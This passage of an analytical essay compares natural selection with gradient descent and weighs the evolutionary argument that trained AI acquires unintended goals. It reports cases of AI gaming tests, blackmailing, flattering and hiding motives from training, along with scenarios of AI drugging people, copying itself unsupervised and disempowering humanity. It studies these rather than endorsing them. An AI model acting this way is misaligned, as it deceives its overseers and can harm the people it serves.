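Okasha distinguishes treating organisms as agents from treating natural selection itself as an agent that tries to make organisms fitter, and thinks the latter often causes confusion. Organisms can be agent-like even if selection has no general tendency to maximise anything. Okasha finds no theoretical proof of such a tendency, and concludes that biologists need evidence to justify assuming that organisms are well adapted.

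### Evolution as an optimiser for inclusive fitness

People who describe evolution as an optimiser usually name inclusive fitness, which includes effects on relatives, as its objective. The biologist William Hamilton showed in 1964 that selection favours helping a relative if

r × b > c,

where c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to the relative, both measured in offspring, and r is their relatedness, which is ½ for full siblings. Giving up one offspring so that a sibling can have three more passes the test, since ½ × 3 = 1.5. An individual that maximised only its own offspring would never do this, but one that maximised its inclusive fitness would.

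Gardner therefore restates Fisher's theorem with inclusive fitness in place of personal fitness. The new version still describes only a partial change, so it doesn't show that organisms reach the maximum. Paternotte (2020), in *Social evolution and the individual-as-maximising-agent analogy*, adds that Grafen's argument that inclusive fitness is the quantity individuals maximise assumes that the effects of different individuals add up. This assumption fails if, say, two siblings can catch large prey only by hunting together, because neither makes a separate contribution. Biologists can generalise Hamilton's rule to such cases by defining b and c as statistical averages over the population. The rule then gives the direction of selection, but Paternotte doubts that there is one general quantity that individuals act as if they were maximising.

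Hubinger and colleagues' statement that evolution selects for inclusive fitness "to a first approximation" is therefore reasonable as a description of which inherited variants tend to spread. The claim that organisms end up with the highest inclusive fitness available to them is much stronger and has several requirements. The best form must breed true, or mutation must supply a version that does. Conditions must stay the same for long enough. Effects on relatives must be roughly additive, and the organism's genes must mostly benefit from the same outcomes. Even then, "highest" means the best response to what others are doing, which in the prisoner's dilemma is to defect.

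Birch suggests looking for principles that hold under such conditions, then checking whether a particular trait's history met those conditions. If a trait is close to the best available form, its history probably met them, and biologists can use that to form hypotheses about how the ancestors mated or inherited the trait. But an organism's falling short of the maximum doesn't show that selection favoured something other than fitness. In the sickle-cell example, selection acts only on survival and reproduction, yet one child in 81 still inherits two copies of the variant.

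## How closely gradient descent resembles natural selection

Even where natural selection doesn't maximise fitness, it changes a population's average traits, and biologists have equations for the size and direction of the change. One of these equations looks much like the gradient descent rule used to train neural networks. People who use evolution to predict what AI systems will be like sometimes cite this similarity, so it matters how similar the underlying mechanisms are.

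### Two equations for evolutionary change

Suppose a population of lizards reproduces without mating, as some species do. Half of them have legs 4 cm long and leave 1 offspring each. The other half have legs 6 cm long and leave 3. Food has become scarce, so every young lizard grows legs 0.2 cm shorter than its parent's.

George Price's equation splits the change in the average into two parts:

change in average = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w × Δz)/w̄.

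Here z is a parent's leg length, w is its number of offspring, w̄ is the average of w, and Δz is the offspring's leg length minus the parent's. The covariance Cov(w, z) measures how strongly fitness and leg length vary together. It is the average of w × z minus the product of the two averages, or 11 − 2 × 5 = 1. Dividing by w̄ = 2 gives 0.5 cm, the effect of selection. E is an average over parents, and the second part is −0.4/2 = −0.2 cm, the effect of poor food. Average leg length rises by 0.3 cm, from 5 to 5.3 cm. Averaging the offspring's leg lengths directly gives the same answer, since three have 5.8 cm legs for every one with 3.8 cm legs.

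Lande's equation, which the biologist Russell Lande developed in the 1970s, covers only the first part and expresses it with a slope:

change in average traits = G × slope of log fitness.

For a single trait, G is the inherited variance. Every lizard's legs are 1 cm from the average length, so the variance is 1. If fitness rises steadily by one offspring per centimetre, the slope of log fitness at the average is 1/2, and the change is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 cm. *Geometric framework for biological evolution* (Vanchurin, 2026) derives Lande's equation from Price's by assuming that offspring resemble their parents on average and that fitness changes almost linearly with the trait across the population. The scarce food breaks the first assumption, so Lande's equation leaves out the loss of 0.2 cm.

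The update rule for gradient descent is

change in parameters = −learning rate × slope of loss.

Gradient descent's rule has a minus sign because training lowers a loss, while selection favours higher fitness. Otherwise the two rules match, with G in place of the learning rate. If the lizards' legs were 4.5 and 5.5 cm long, the variance would be 0.25 and the same slope would increase their average length by only 0.125 cm.

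Natural selection resembles gradient descent less closely when there are several traits, because G then also contains the covariances between them. Suppose lizards that inherit longer legs also tend to inherit longer tails, with a covariance of 0.6, and tail length has no effect on survival. If the selection gradient on leg length is 0.5, tails still lengthen by 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 cm, whereas plain gradient descent does not change a parameter whose slope is zero. Strong selection also uses up the genetic variation it depends on and slows down until mutation restores it, while an engineer can keep the learning rate wherever it works best.

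### One form for many algorithms

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, extends the comparison to most learning algorithms. Starting from the Price equation, Frank arrives at

change in parameters = M × f + b + ξ.

The force f is usually the slope of performance. The metric M stretches or shrinks the step in each direction. The bias b covers changes from other sources, and ξ is random noise. For the lizards, M × f is 0.5 cm and b is −0.2 cm.

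Under natural selection, M is the covariance of the traits. In plain gradient descent, M is a learning rate that is the same in every direction. In Newton's method, an older way of finding a maximum or minimum, M makes steps longer where the slope changes slowly and shorter where it changes fast. Adam, a widely used method for training neural networks, scales each parameter's step according to the size of its recent gradients. Adam's bias is momentum, which carries part of earlier steps into the next one. The noise comes from training on small random batches of data.

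This is a useful way to sort algorithms, and it shows where an engineer has choices that nature doesn't. But Frank calls the formula "simply a notational partition of change into specific parts". The formula doesn't show that evolution could carry out any particular algorithm.

### Gradient descent by mutation

A stronger result comes from Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, who proved that random mutation and selection can imitate gradient descent. Their procedure adds a small random number to every parameter of a network. If the loss doesn't rise, the change stays. If the loss rises by ΔL, the change stays with probability e^(−β × ΔL), so a larger β means stricter selection. As the mutations become very small, the average over many runs follows gradient descent with

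learning rate = β × σ²/2,

where σ is the typical size of a mutation.

In the helpline example, σ = 0.01 and β = 1 would give a learning rate of 0.00005, 2,000 times smaller than the 0.1 used before. At the starting point, where the slope is −8, θ would rise by an average of 0.0004 per attempt. A typical mutation is 25 times larger, so the progress would be hard to see without averaging.

Whitelam and colleagues tested the result on a network with 7,489 parameters that had to learn a sine curve. They kept only mutations that didn't raise the loss. Averaged over 100 runs, the parameters closely followed those of a network trained by a version of gradient descent whose step length doesn't depend on how steep the slope is. In another test, on a smaller network, they sometimes kept mutations that raised the loss. Individual runs then looked little like gradient descent, but the average of 1,000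 runs resembled it.

The match is exact only for vanishingly small mutations, and the mutation procedure involves a single network, with no population or reproduction. Whitelam and colleagues say that more complicated schemes, such as populations of networks that communicate, don't correspond to simple gradient descent. The theorem also describes averages over many runs, so it is a poor guide to the outcome of human evolution, which happened only once.

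Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, objects that the rule for accepting mutations comes from physics rather than genetics, and that Frank's formula is "taxonomic rather than generative". Grimmer starts instead from a population that reproduces asexually, with random mutation, and follows a lineage with little variation. The lineage's average climbs the slope of log fitness, with its variance acting as the learning rate. It also drifts at random, and the amount of drift must satisfy

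variance of drift = variance added by mutation − growth in the lineage's variance.

For example, if mutation adds a variance of 0.04 per generation and the lineage's own variance stays constant, the lineage's average must also make random jumps with a variance of 0.04, which is a standard deviation of 0.2. Gradient descent on random batches becomes a faithful simulation of asexual evolution if a programmer adds these random jumps as noise. For Adam, the programmer must also change the momentum.

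Grimmer's derivation assumes that genes don't recombine and that an individual's fitness doesn't depend on how common other types are. The first assumption fails for the moths in the previous section, and the second fails for the players of the prisoner's dilemma. Both fail for humans, whose evolution people usually want to compare with AI training.

According to Vanchurin, which learning algorithm evolution most resembles depends on how G relates to random fluctuations in selection. One relation would make evolution like ordinary gradient descent on random batches, and another would make it more like Adam. Biologists have measured G in many species, but Vanchurin reports that nobody has directly measured the fluctuations.

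### What a shared equation proves

The Price equation holds for any change in any population, because it follows from the definition of an average. Suppose a shop sells mugs at several prices. The average price on the shelf changes during the week because some mugs sell faster than others and the owner reprices the rest. If "fitness" means the fraction of each kind still on the shelf, the Price equation gives this change exactly. The equation therefore applies even to processes that don't involve learning or goals.

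Lande's equation and the mutation theorem give the comparison more substance, since both describe movement along a slope. But gradient descent trained both GPT-3 and the helpline formula, which multiplies the number of callers by 3, so sharing this update rule with evolution doesn't show whether a trained system has a mind like ours. What training produces depends heavily on what the parameters control and what the score rewards.

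*Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (Arthur, 2026) places gradient descent and natural selection in an even broader category. A system belongs to it if its features vary at random, some of its states last longer than others, and each state lasts about as long as the states shortly before it. Neural network training qualifies because the parameters change less as they approach the best values. An aspen grove that spreads through its roots also qualifies.

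Evolution and training can both find results that pure luck would almost never produce. Guessing a 23-letter phrase at random, once per second, would take about 10²⁵ years. Keeping each correct letter and changing only the others would take about 10 minutes. This explains how both processes can build complicated machinery that nobody designed. However, the same kind of process also shapes aspen groves, which don't want anything.

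Arthur considers the objection that gradient descent doesn't vary parameters at random, because the gradient directs each change. He replies that selective breeding is also directed and still counts as selection. This only partly answers the objection, since a breeder picks among variants that arose at random, whereas the gradient specifies the change itself.

The similarity most relevant to the question of goals is that gradient descent and natural selection both shape a system by a standard outside it. Lizards can evolve longer legs without knowing how many descendants they will have, and a reward can change a model's parameters without ever being an input to the model. The standard therefore doesn't settle what the system aims at, if it aims at anything.

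### Genomes and weights

Gradient descent changes learned content directly, because a language model's weights contain what it has learned about subjects such as French. Natural selection changes the conditions under which a brain learns. A human genome specifies a brain that can learn French or the rules of chess, along with innate rewards such as the taste of sugar, but it doesn't contain the language or the rules themselves. Critics of the evolution analogy conclude that developers have far more control over what a model learns than evolution had over what people learn.

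The contrast is real but less sharp than it sounds. A language model can learn an invented word from its prompt without any change to its weights, so the weights also specify a learning process. In post-training, a reward model is somewhat like innate rewards, because developers train it first and then use it to train the model that acts.

Selection can also affect what animals learn by changing where they start. Frank describes a simplified version of a model by Hinton and Nowlan in which each individual inherits a string of 20 ones and zeros. Only one of the 1,048,576 possible strings brings success, so selection alone can't favour strings that are closer to it. If individuals can also learn by changing digits at random during their lives, those that find the successful string leave more offspring. They pass on the string they were born with, not the one they learned. An individual born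 with 18 correct digits is more likely to succeed than one born with 10, so selection now moves the inherited strings towards the target.

### Learning that dies with the learner

The AI researcher Quintin Pope argues that evolution and AI training differ most in what happens to learning. In evolution, natural selection adjusts genomes, and each genome builds a brain that does its own learning. If a brain makes two updates per second, it makes more than a billion in a 20-year generation. When the animal dies, what its brain learned is lost, and natural selection makes one small change to the genomes.

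Human culture got around this bottleneck. Pope estimates that even if only one ten-thousandth of what each generation learned reached the next, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution. On this account, human abilities grew suddenly because people began passing on knowledge that other animals lose. AI training already keeps what it learns from one update to the next, so the human case gives no reason to expect a similar jump from AI.

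On goals, Pope concludes that a person who grows up in a modern city learns from modern rewards and so is a newly trained learner, unlike a finished AI model that developers release into unfamiliar conditions.

Some AI training, such as model-agnostic meta-learning, has two levels. An inner loop trains a model on one task, and an outer loop adjusts the starting weights and discards what the inner loop learned. This closely resembles evolution, but Pope points out that the inner loop used only 10 to 40 times as much computing as the outer one, and that later researchers got similar results with almost no inner-loop computing.

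A language model also loses what it learned from a conversation when the conversation ends, unless something stores it. Agents that left notes for one another would get around this bottleneck much as humans did through culture. Based on Pope's numbers, the gain would probably be smaller than it was for humans, because the weights already contain so much, but this depends on how much agents can learn while in use. Pope also accepts that AI could advance very quickly by contributing to AI research. His argument is a strong reason not to predict a jump just because humans had one, but a weaker reason to think that no jump will happen.

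### Populations and moving targets

Natural selection works on a population, while developers usually train one large model at a time. This difference matters less for the direction of change than one might expect, since the mutation theorem applies to a single network and Grimmer's derivation treats a training run as one lineage among many. But a single set of weights can't split and keep several solutions, as a population does when one species becomes two.

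A population also contains rivals, so what counts as fit keeps changing. Bacteria that make a toxin and its antidote do well in some conditions, and bacteria that save that energy do better in others. The loss for predicting a fixed collection of text doesn't change in this way.

In reinforcement learning with several agents, as with AlphaZero, the tactics that work change as the opponents improve, while the test of success stays the same. In this respect, natural selection resembles training against opponents more than training on fixed data.

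### Feedback to individual parts

Gradient descent calculates the slope of the loss separately for every weight. Natural selection gives much cruder feedback. If a bird inherits one gene for better camouflage and another for a weaker stomach, the feedback on both is the number of chicks the bird raises. Recombination can separate the two genes over many generations, but gradient descent could improve the equivalent of both in one step.

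The mutation procedure shows how large this difference can be. When only mutations that don't raise the loss survive, the average useful movement per attempt is about 0.4σ, however many parameters there are. The length of a mutation is about σ times the square root of the number of parameters. The mutation is therefore about 217 times longer than the useful movement for the network with 7,489 parameters, and would be about a million times longer for one the size of GPT-3.

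This precision gives developers an advantage that evolution lacked, but a limited one. In reinforcement learning, a model may write a long program and receive a single reward. The gradient measures exactly how each weight affected the probability of that program, but it doesn't identify which lines deserved the reward. If the program earned its reward by fooling the tests, the update strengthens that habit just as precisely.

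Neither natural selection nor gradient descent acts directly on parts that don't affect fitness or the loss. A gene with no effect on fitness changes only through mutation and chance, or because it sits near a gene that does affect fitness. A weight with no effect on the loss doesn't change unless developers add a rule that pulls all weights towards zero, which they often do. Both processes can therefore leave parts in place that were inactive during selection or training but might matter later.

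The table sets out which of these likenesses and differences bear on what a trained system aims at.

| Feature | Likeness or difference | Bearing on learned goals |
|---|---|---|
| Price equation | Both fit it, as does any changing population | None |
| Small steps along a slope | Close likeness under restrictive assumptions | Little, since the same rule also trains systems without goals |
| Building up improbable designs | Likeness | Indirect, it helps to explain how complex abilities arise |
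| Standard of success outside the system | Likeness | Strong, the system need not aim at that standard |
| What the process adjusts | Genomes that build learners, or weights that contain learned content | Strong, though models also learn from prompts |
| What happens to learning | Mostly lost at death without culture, or kept in the weights | Strong for comparing modern humans with released models, and for predicting sudden jumps in ability |
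| Number of candidates | A population, or usually one model | Little by itself |
| Stability of the target | Shifting in evolution and in training against opponents, fixed for a fixed set of text | Some, because different behaviour succeeds at different times |
| Precision of feedback | One outcome per organism, or a slope for every weight | Strong, but precise feedback can still reinforce the wrong behaviour |

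## What human evolution shows about the goals of trained systems

A system shaped by an outside standard need not adopt that standard as its own goal. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, go much further in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In the chapter "You Don't Get What You Train For", they use human evolution to argue that a powerful AI would almost certainly want something other than what its developers trained it for. They conclude that such an AI would kill everyone.

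### The argument

The argument has five steps:

1. Natural selection favoured humans who passed on their genes.
2. It produced people with drives, such as a taste for sugar and a desire for sex, that led to surviving children where their ancestors lived. It didn't produce people whose aim was to pass on genes.
3. When people gained knowledge and technology, they found ways to satisfy these drives without reproducing.
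4. Gradient descent also keeps whatever improves the score, so an AI will have drives that merely went together with high scores in training.
5. A far more capable AI will find new ways to satisfy its drives, and almost none of them will be good for people.

Contraception lets people have sex without having children. The taste for sweet food is the other main example of a trait that stopped serving reproduction. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) explains that people who enjoyed sugar sought out energy-rich food and were more likely to survive, but their descendants invented sucralose, which tastes sweet and provides no energy. The book's example of the peacock's tail shows that the results of selection are hard to foresee, but it is weaker because the tail still serves reproduction by attracting mates.

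In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares explain why selection produced drives. A squirrel could hide nuts because it wanted descendants and expected a hard winter. But that would take a brain that understood winter, food and mating, and squirrels' ancestors had to survive many winters without such a brain. Selection could much more easily produce an urge to hide nuts. Similarly, linking the taste of sugar to an existing reward system took fewer genetic changes than building in a concept of nutrition.

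This idea is older than the debate about AI. In the early 1990s, the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides argued that organisms carry out adaptations rather than aim at fitness. Beavers, for example, plug holes where they hear running water, but in experiments they ignored visible leaks that people had silenced. A beaver that aimed to keep its pond full would have plugged those too.

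### A weak conclusion and a strong one

Human evolution supports the weak conclusion that selecting for something need not produce a creature that wants it. One clear example is enough to establish this. This conclusion undermines the usual reason for thinking that a trained system aims at its training objective, which is that training selected the system for scoring well on that objective.

The strong conclusion is that trained AI will probably want something alien to us. In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares call the preferences of a mature AI "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". AI Frontiers gives the example of a hypothetical AI that learns to win people's approval and, once it has more power, drugs them so that they express happiness. To reach the strong conclusion, Yudkowsky and Soares also have to show that training usually goes wrong in this way and that developers can't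 find and correct the result. They offer further reasons that don't come from human evolution, for instance that some problems would appear only after an AI had reflected on its own aims or built new AIs.

One can easily accept the weak conclusion and reject the strong one. In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue by Zack Davis, a pessimist named Doomimir says evolution has disproved the idea that training on a reward produces a system that pursues that reward. An optimist named Simplicia agrees that the idea is a bad one, and says that developers should instead work out what each kind of training does produce.

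### Whether fitness was ever the target

Some critics reject the first step of the argument, that evolution selected for fitness. Suppose a pigeon breeder lets every white bird breed but only half of the grey ones. White birds then have twice the fitness of grey ones. The breeder is selecting for whiteness, and it would be odd to say the breeder is selecting for fitness, which only measures how strong the selection is. On this view, natural selection favoured particular traits, such as enjoying sex, wanting children and protecting them. People still have those traits, so evolution produced what it selected for. Simplicia uses the same reasoning to describe humans as the result of selection for mating, hunting, finding allies and avoiding disease.

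The best reply is that the test stays the same while the traits needed to pass it change. That explains why dark peppered moths became common when soot darkened English trees during the Industrial Revolution, and pale ones when the air cleared. Saying only that selection favoured darkness and later paleness leaves out what connects the two changes. The pigeons are different because the breeder's taste came first and determined which birds reproduced.

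Both descriptions of human evolution are accurate, just as we can say a frog snaps to catch flies or to catch food. Which one we choose affects whether we call the human case a failure, but the choice matters less to a developer. Developers might reward cheerful replies because customers who get them have usually had their problems solved. If the model later stays cheerful but solves nothing, the developers have the trait they selected for but not the result they wanted. The weak conclusion therefore still holds despite this objection. The objection counts more against the strong conclusion, because the traits turned out to be durable and fairly ordinary.

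### What birth rates show

Other critics accept fitness as the target but argue that people achieve it quite well. The world's population has more than tripled since 1950, and most people want children. In one 2022 survey, only 22% of respondents neither had children nor wanted any. These critics add that a stronger urge to reproduce might have left less time for the cooperation and invention that later allowed billions of people to live.

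Population growth is poor evidence here, though. Selection depends on how inherited variants fare relative to each other within a population, and every variant can triple in number without any gaining on the others. The population also grew largely because more children survived, while women had fewer children. In *A lot of people want kids*, another part of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares report that births per woman fell in every region between 1950 and 2023, from roughly 3 or 4 to 2 or fewer in the most industrialised regions.

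Where nearly all children survive, a population needs about 2.1 births per woman to replace itself. At 1.5 births per woman, each generation is about 71% as large as the one before, and after three generations it is about 36% of the original size. People in rich countries could afford to raise more children than that, so it is hard to believe they are having as many descendants as they can. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that sperm banks have to pay their donors. This is slightly misleading, because the banks turn away most applicants, but a man whose overriding aim was to spread his genes would still apply, and most men never do.

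However, contraception is a less dramatic break with the past than the argument suggests. Sex was never enough to produce descendants, because babies die without care, and people limited their families long before modern contraceptives. Among the Ayoreo, a foraging people in Bolivia, anthropologists recorded 54 infanticides in 141 births. Foragers generally have fewer children than farmers, since a small child is a burden to people who move camp but a useful worker on a farm. People today may therefore be weighing children against other things much as their ancestors did. But limiting births could increase the number of foragers' children who survived to adulthood, while in a rich country it mostly just reduces the number of children.

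Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even people who want children don't care about genes. They imagine a treatment that replaces all the DNA in a person's cells with other machinery, prevents every illness and leaves the personality unchanged. They expect most parents would be delighted for their children to have it. Critics answer that natural selection spreads inherited traits, so passing them on by a route other than DNA would still count as success.

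The answer works if the new machinery copies each parent's inherited traits into the next generation. If everyone received the same standard machinery, inheritance would end, and parents who accepted the treatment would be giving up their genetic contribution for their children's health. Many probably would accept it, though that is a guess about an imaginary treatment. Observed birth rates are enough to show that people don't maximise fitness.

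The birth rates also show that the desire for children has remained a much better proxy for fitness than the taste for sweet food. Both went together with fitness in the past, and the desire for children still does for most people. This does not reassure Yudkowsky and Soares, because they expect further technology to separate even the good proxies from fitness. They think an AI with a similarly partial concern for kindness would eventually find a substitute for it that no human would want. The human record so far does not establish that the good proxies will fail too.

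### One case, chosen afterwards

Human evolution is a single case, so it is weak evidence of how often selecting for a result fails to produce a desire for it. Suppose someone starts by treating every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. One failure raises their estimate from 50% to 67%, but they can be 95% confident only that the rate is above 22%. Even this overstates the evidence, because it treats human evolution as a random draw from a group that includes AI training.

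Doomimir argues that nobody picked human evolution for its result, because it is the only known example of an optimisation process that produced general intelligence. That is a fair defence of the choice of species, but not of the choice of examples within it. Sucralose and contraception come up because they let people satisfy a drive without its old effect, but thirst, fear of heights and affection for babies mostly still help people survive and reproduce.

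The human case may also have been more predictable than the book suggests. Simplicia thinks aliens who watched early humans could have predicted that their civilised descendants would care about sex, sugar and fun, and not about gene frequency. The aliens probably couldn't have foreseen sucralose, which required a particular discovery in chemistry. A forecast of what an AI will care about would already be valuable to a developer, because it would show which drives to correct before the AI gained more options.

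In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, the founders of the AI company Mechanize, object that the theory makes no predictions testable on existing AI. Yudkowsky and Soares do list some supporting cases, including a model that cheated on coding tasks, one that resorted to blackmail in a test, and ChatGPT's flattery, which they compare to the squirrel's urge to hide nuts. Barnett and colleagues reply that all the listed behaviour is recognisably human, so it is at least as good evidence for human-like drives as for alien ones.

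This reply is a good objection to the word "alien", but it doesn't make the cases harmless. A customer-service model that lied to protect itself would not be doing what its developers intended, even if its reasons resembled a dishonest employee's. The cases are therefore some evidence that training can produce unintended behaviour, but they don't show that the behaviour comes from lasting drives, or that those drives would be strange.

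### Breeding and growing up

Critics of the argument often propose other comparisons, and each suggests something different about the same system. The table applies them to a customer-service model trained on ratings.

| Comparison | What corresponds to the developers | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Nothing, since nobody chose the standard | The model acquires drives that went together with high ratings, and satisfies them in unforeseen ways when it has more options |
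| Selective breeding | The breeder | The model treats customers well in situations like those the developers checked, with side effects where they didn't look |
| Learning within a lifetime | Innate rewards, parents and teachers | The model comes to value much of what training rewarded, along with some things nobody planned |

The AI researcher Paul Christiano prefers to compare training to selective breeding. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano calls natural selection a relatively weak analogy, mainly because developers can shape training deliberately. Christiano expects that humans bred to be friendly and to accept correction would quite likely stay that way across the range of current human behaviour. If the smartest of them kept running the breeding programme carefully, it might not break down until their descendants' abilities far exceeded ours. Christiano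 still sees a good chance that AI will permanently disempower humanity, but on this point the breeding comparison leads to a much more tentative conclusion than the book's.

Dogs are the obvious example of selective breeding producing the behaviour people wanted. Breeders have made many breeds that hardly ever attack people, and did so faster than any process indifferent to human wishes would have. It's less clear what a dog with superhuman intelligence would want, and it might prefer an ideal owner to the one it has.

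Selective breeding has also produced traits that breeders did not want. Doomimir mentions breeders who picked the hens that laid the most eggs in a coop and got aggressive hens that made their neighbours lay fewer. Suppose five peaceful hens each lay 6 eggs a week, for a total of 30. An aggressive hen then replaces one of them, lays 7 eggs, and makes each of the other four lay one fewer. The total drops to 7 + 4 × 5 = 27, but the aggressive hen has the best individual record, so the breeder keeps her chicks. Researchers also selected for small insect populations, hoping the insects would restrain their breeding, and got insects that ate one another's larvae.

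Simplicia answers that these breeders hadn't thought carefully about what they were selecting for. Someone who scored whole coops would not have favoured the bully. Her answer is right about the hens, but it means the outcome depends on developers noticing such mistakes in advance. A model's behaviour can also vary in far more ways than a hen's, so there are more places for a side effect to go unnoticed.

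In a related argument, the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks claims that competition among AI systems is a form of natural selection and will favour selfish ones. In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich use the breeding comparison to reply that this depends on who controls reproduction. Breeders often kill aggressive dogs or keep them from breeding, so selection among dogs has favoured obedience. AI systems are domesticated in the same sense, because people decide which models to develop, copy and release.

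Boudry and Friederich add that domesticated doesn't mean safe. Some people breed dogs to fight, and an army might select AI systems for being lethal. AI systems could also "go feral" by copying themselves without supervision, and blind selection could then favour those best at surviving and gathering resources. Boudry and Friederich's reply therefore holds only while people control the copying.

Learning within a lifetime resembles gradient descent more closely than natural selection does, because it changes the brain directly. Barnett and colleagues infer that upbringing is a better guide than evolution to the goals of trained systems, and they say of upbringing, "You do get what you train for." For example, a child who grows up where everyone considers it immoral to lend money at interest will very likely think so too.

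The comparison also changes what the sweet-food example means. If each person is a newly trained learner, as Pope argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), people today like ice cream because they have eaten it and found it rewarding, not because a taste formed in the ancestral environment misfires in a new one. Pope's *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* adds that evolution couldn't penalise a love of ice cream before ice cream existed, whereas developers can penalise a model for unwanted behaviour. However, developers can penalise only behaviour they have seen and recognised.

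But lifetime learning is only partly reassuring. If an engineer had designed the human brain's innate rewards to make people reproduce, with pain to prevent injury, sweetness to encourage eating, and curiosity to encourage exploration, the engineer would be surprised by the results. People avoid ladders out of superstition, take drugs to suppress their hunger, and explore imaginary landscapes in video games. The comparison is more hopeful if developers are like parents, who pass on much of their culture, than if they are like this engineer, who sets the rewards but can't control what people learn from them. Developers of language models do some of both, since they choose the training text as well as the rewards.

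In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the mechanisms differ greatly but draw the opposite lesson. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, too little for a complete guide to when lying is safe. Selection therefore made some people honest and friendly, since being a real friend was a simple way to look like one. Gradient descent can store an enormous number of conversational patterns, so it could produce a model that imitates friendship without having any, which they compare to predicting what drunk people will say without getting drunk.

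Barnett and colleagues find this direct control reassuring, while Yudkowsky and Soares see it as a reason to expect imitation. Both inferences are reasonable, and more reasoning about genomes can't settle which is right. That requires testing what a friendly model does when friendliness no longer benefits it.

### Whether the argument condemns all descendants

The economist Robin Hanson argues in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025) that the same reasoning applies to future humans, who will also change through selection and learning. If we can't predict what changed creatures will want, and creatures with unpredictable wants will kill anyone weaker, then we should fear our own descendants as much as AI. Few people accept that conclusion, so Hanson thinks something must be wrong with the reasoning.

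Some people told Hanson that AI will change faster, or that human desires are less flexible. Hanson answers that human culture also changes quickly and has made people want very different things. A better reply, in a comment under the essay, is that random changes to an engine's blueprint will ruin it, while a competent engineer's changes may not. On this view, good values survive when creatures who have them deliberately create others who share them, and the danger is leaving the result to chance.

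This doesn't fully answer Hanson, because people still value joy and friendship after a few thousand years of cultural change, most of which nobody engineered. These values probably lasted because each generation starts with much the same brain and innate rewards. Yudkowsky and Soares can say that AI lacks this common starting point, but then their strong conclusion needs a claim about how different AI is from us to begin with, as well as the general lesson that selection is unreliable. Critics will answer that language models do start with something in common with us, because they learn from human writing.

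### What is left for the analogy

Experiments on AI models should reduce the weight given to the evolution analogy, just as a patient's blood test reduces the weight a doctor gives to the average result for people of that age. Researchers can train two copies of a model that differ in one respect, then compare them in situations that training didn't include. Nobody could do the same with human evolution, for example by rerunning it without sugar. For questions about existing models, even a mediocre experiment of this kind is better evidence than human evolution.

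The analogy remains more relevant to systems much more capable than any that researchers have tested. The book argues that developers must solve the problem before an AI is strong enough to defeat them, and that the solution must then work the first time. Human drives, for example, worked well until humans became much more powerful. Barnett and colleagues object that AI will pass through many intermediate levels of power, at which people can observe problems and fix them. Christiano similarly expects training to continue as abilities gradually increase, so that no system faces one enormous leap. Evolution could not correct human drives in this way, because culture changed human life far faster than selection could respond.

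Even in this role, the analogy leaves out the possibility that an AI might behave well because it knows it is being selected. Christiano thinks that, beyond some level of ability, AI systems with very different motives could all score well in training, because scoring well would help them keep their influence. Boudry and Friederich likewise accept that a selfish AI that understood how people were selecting it might hide its motives. Early humans didn't know that natural selection existed, so they couldn't have changed their behaviour to get past it. We therefore can't use their history to estimate how often AI systems that behave well in a test do so because they know about the test.

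## Whether trained networks search for ways to reach a goal

Arguments from human evolution assume that training leaves an AI system with drives of some kind. To show that a trained network has a goal under Hubinger and colleagues' strict definition, an experimenter has to find inside it both a search process and an objective that the network represents separately from its plan. Changing that objective should then redirect the search.

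### Reading a network and changing it

While a network processes an input, each unit outputs a number called an activation. In probing, researchers record activations for many inputs and train a simple classifier, the probe, to predict something from them. Suppose a probe could predict from a customer-service model's activations, before the model wrote a word, whether the customer would get a refund. That would show that the network contains the information, but the model might not be using it. The customer's complaint alone may be enough to predict the refund, and the activations contain much of what the model has just read.

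To find out whether the network uses the information, researchers change some activations while the network runs and check whether its output changes. They can set activations to zero (ablation), replace them with activations from a different input (patching), or add a pattern that represents a concept (steering). If patching in activations from a conversation that ended in a refusal makes the model refuse, the model was using the information in those activations.

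### Look-ahead in a chess network

The chess program Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with a separate search program. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network alone to find out whether it works out future moves or relies on patterns in the current position. The network reads a position once and gives every legal move a probability. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept about 22,500 that the network solved but a weaker version did not.

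In one puzzle, White wins by moving a knight to g6. Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. Leela has separate activations for each of the 64 squares. If it looks ahead, the activations for h4 should affect whether it chooses the knight move, even though that move doesn't involve h4.

To test this, the researchers slightly altered each position in a way that changed Leela's preferred move but made little difference to the weaker network. They then patched activations from the altered position into the original run, one square at a time. About two thirds of the way through the network, patching the square of the player's second move lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential unrelated square in each puzzle lowered the log-odds by only 0.55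 on average, which would reduce 50% to 37%. A probe also identified the square of the player's second move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a copy of the network with random weights.

This is strong evidence of look-ahead in difficult positions, but not of search. A network can follow one line of play without comparing it with others, and Jenner and colleagues didn't test for comparison. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports evidence that Leela considers several sequences of moves and can process positions up to seven moves ahead, although this varies greatly between positions.

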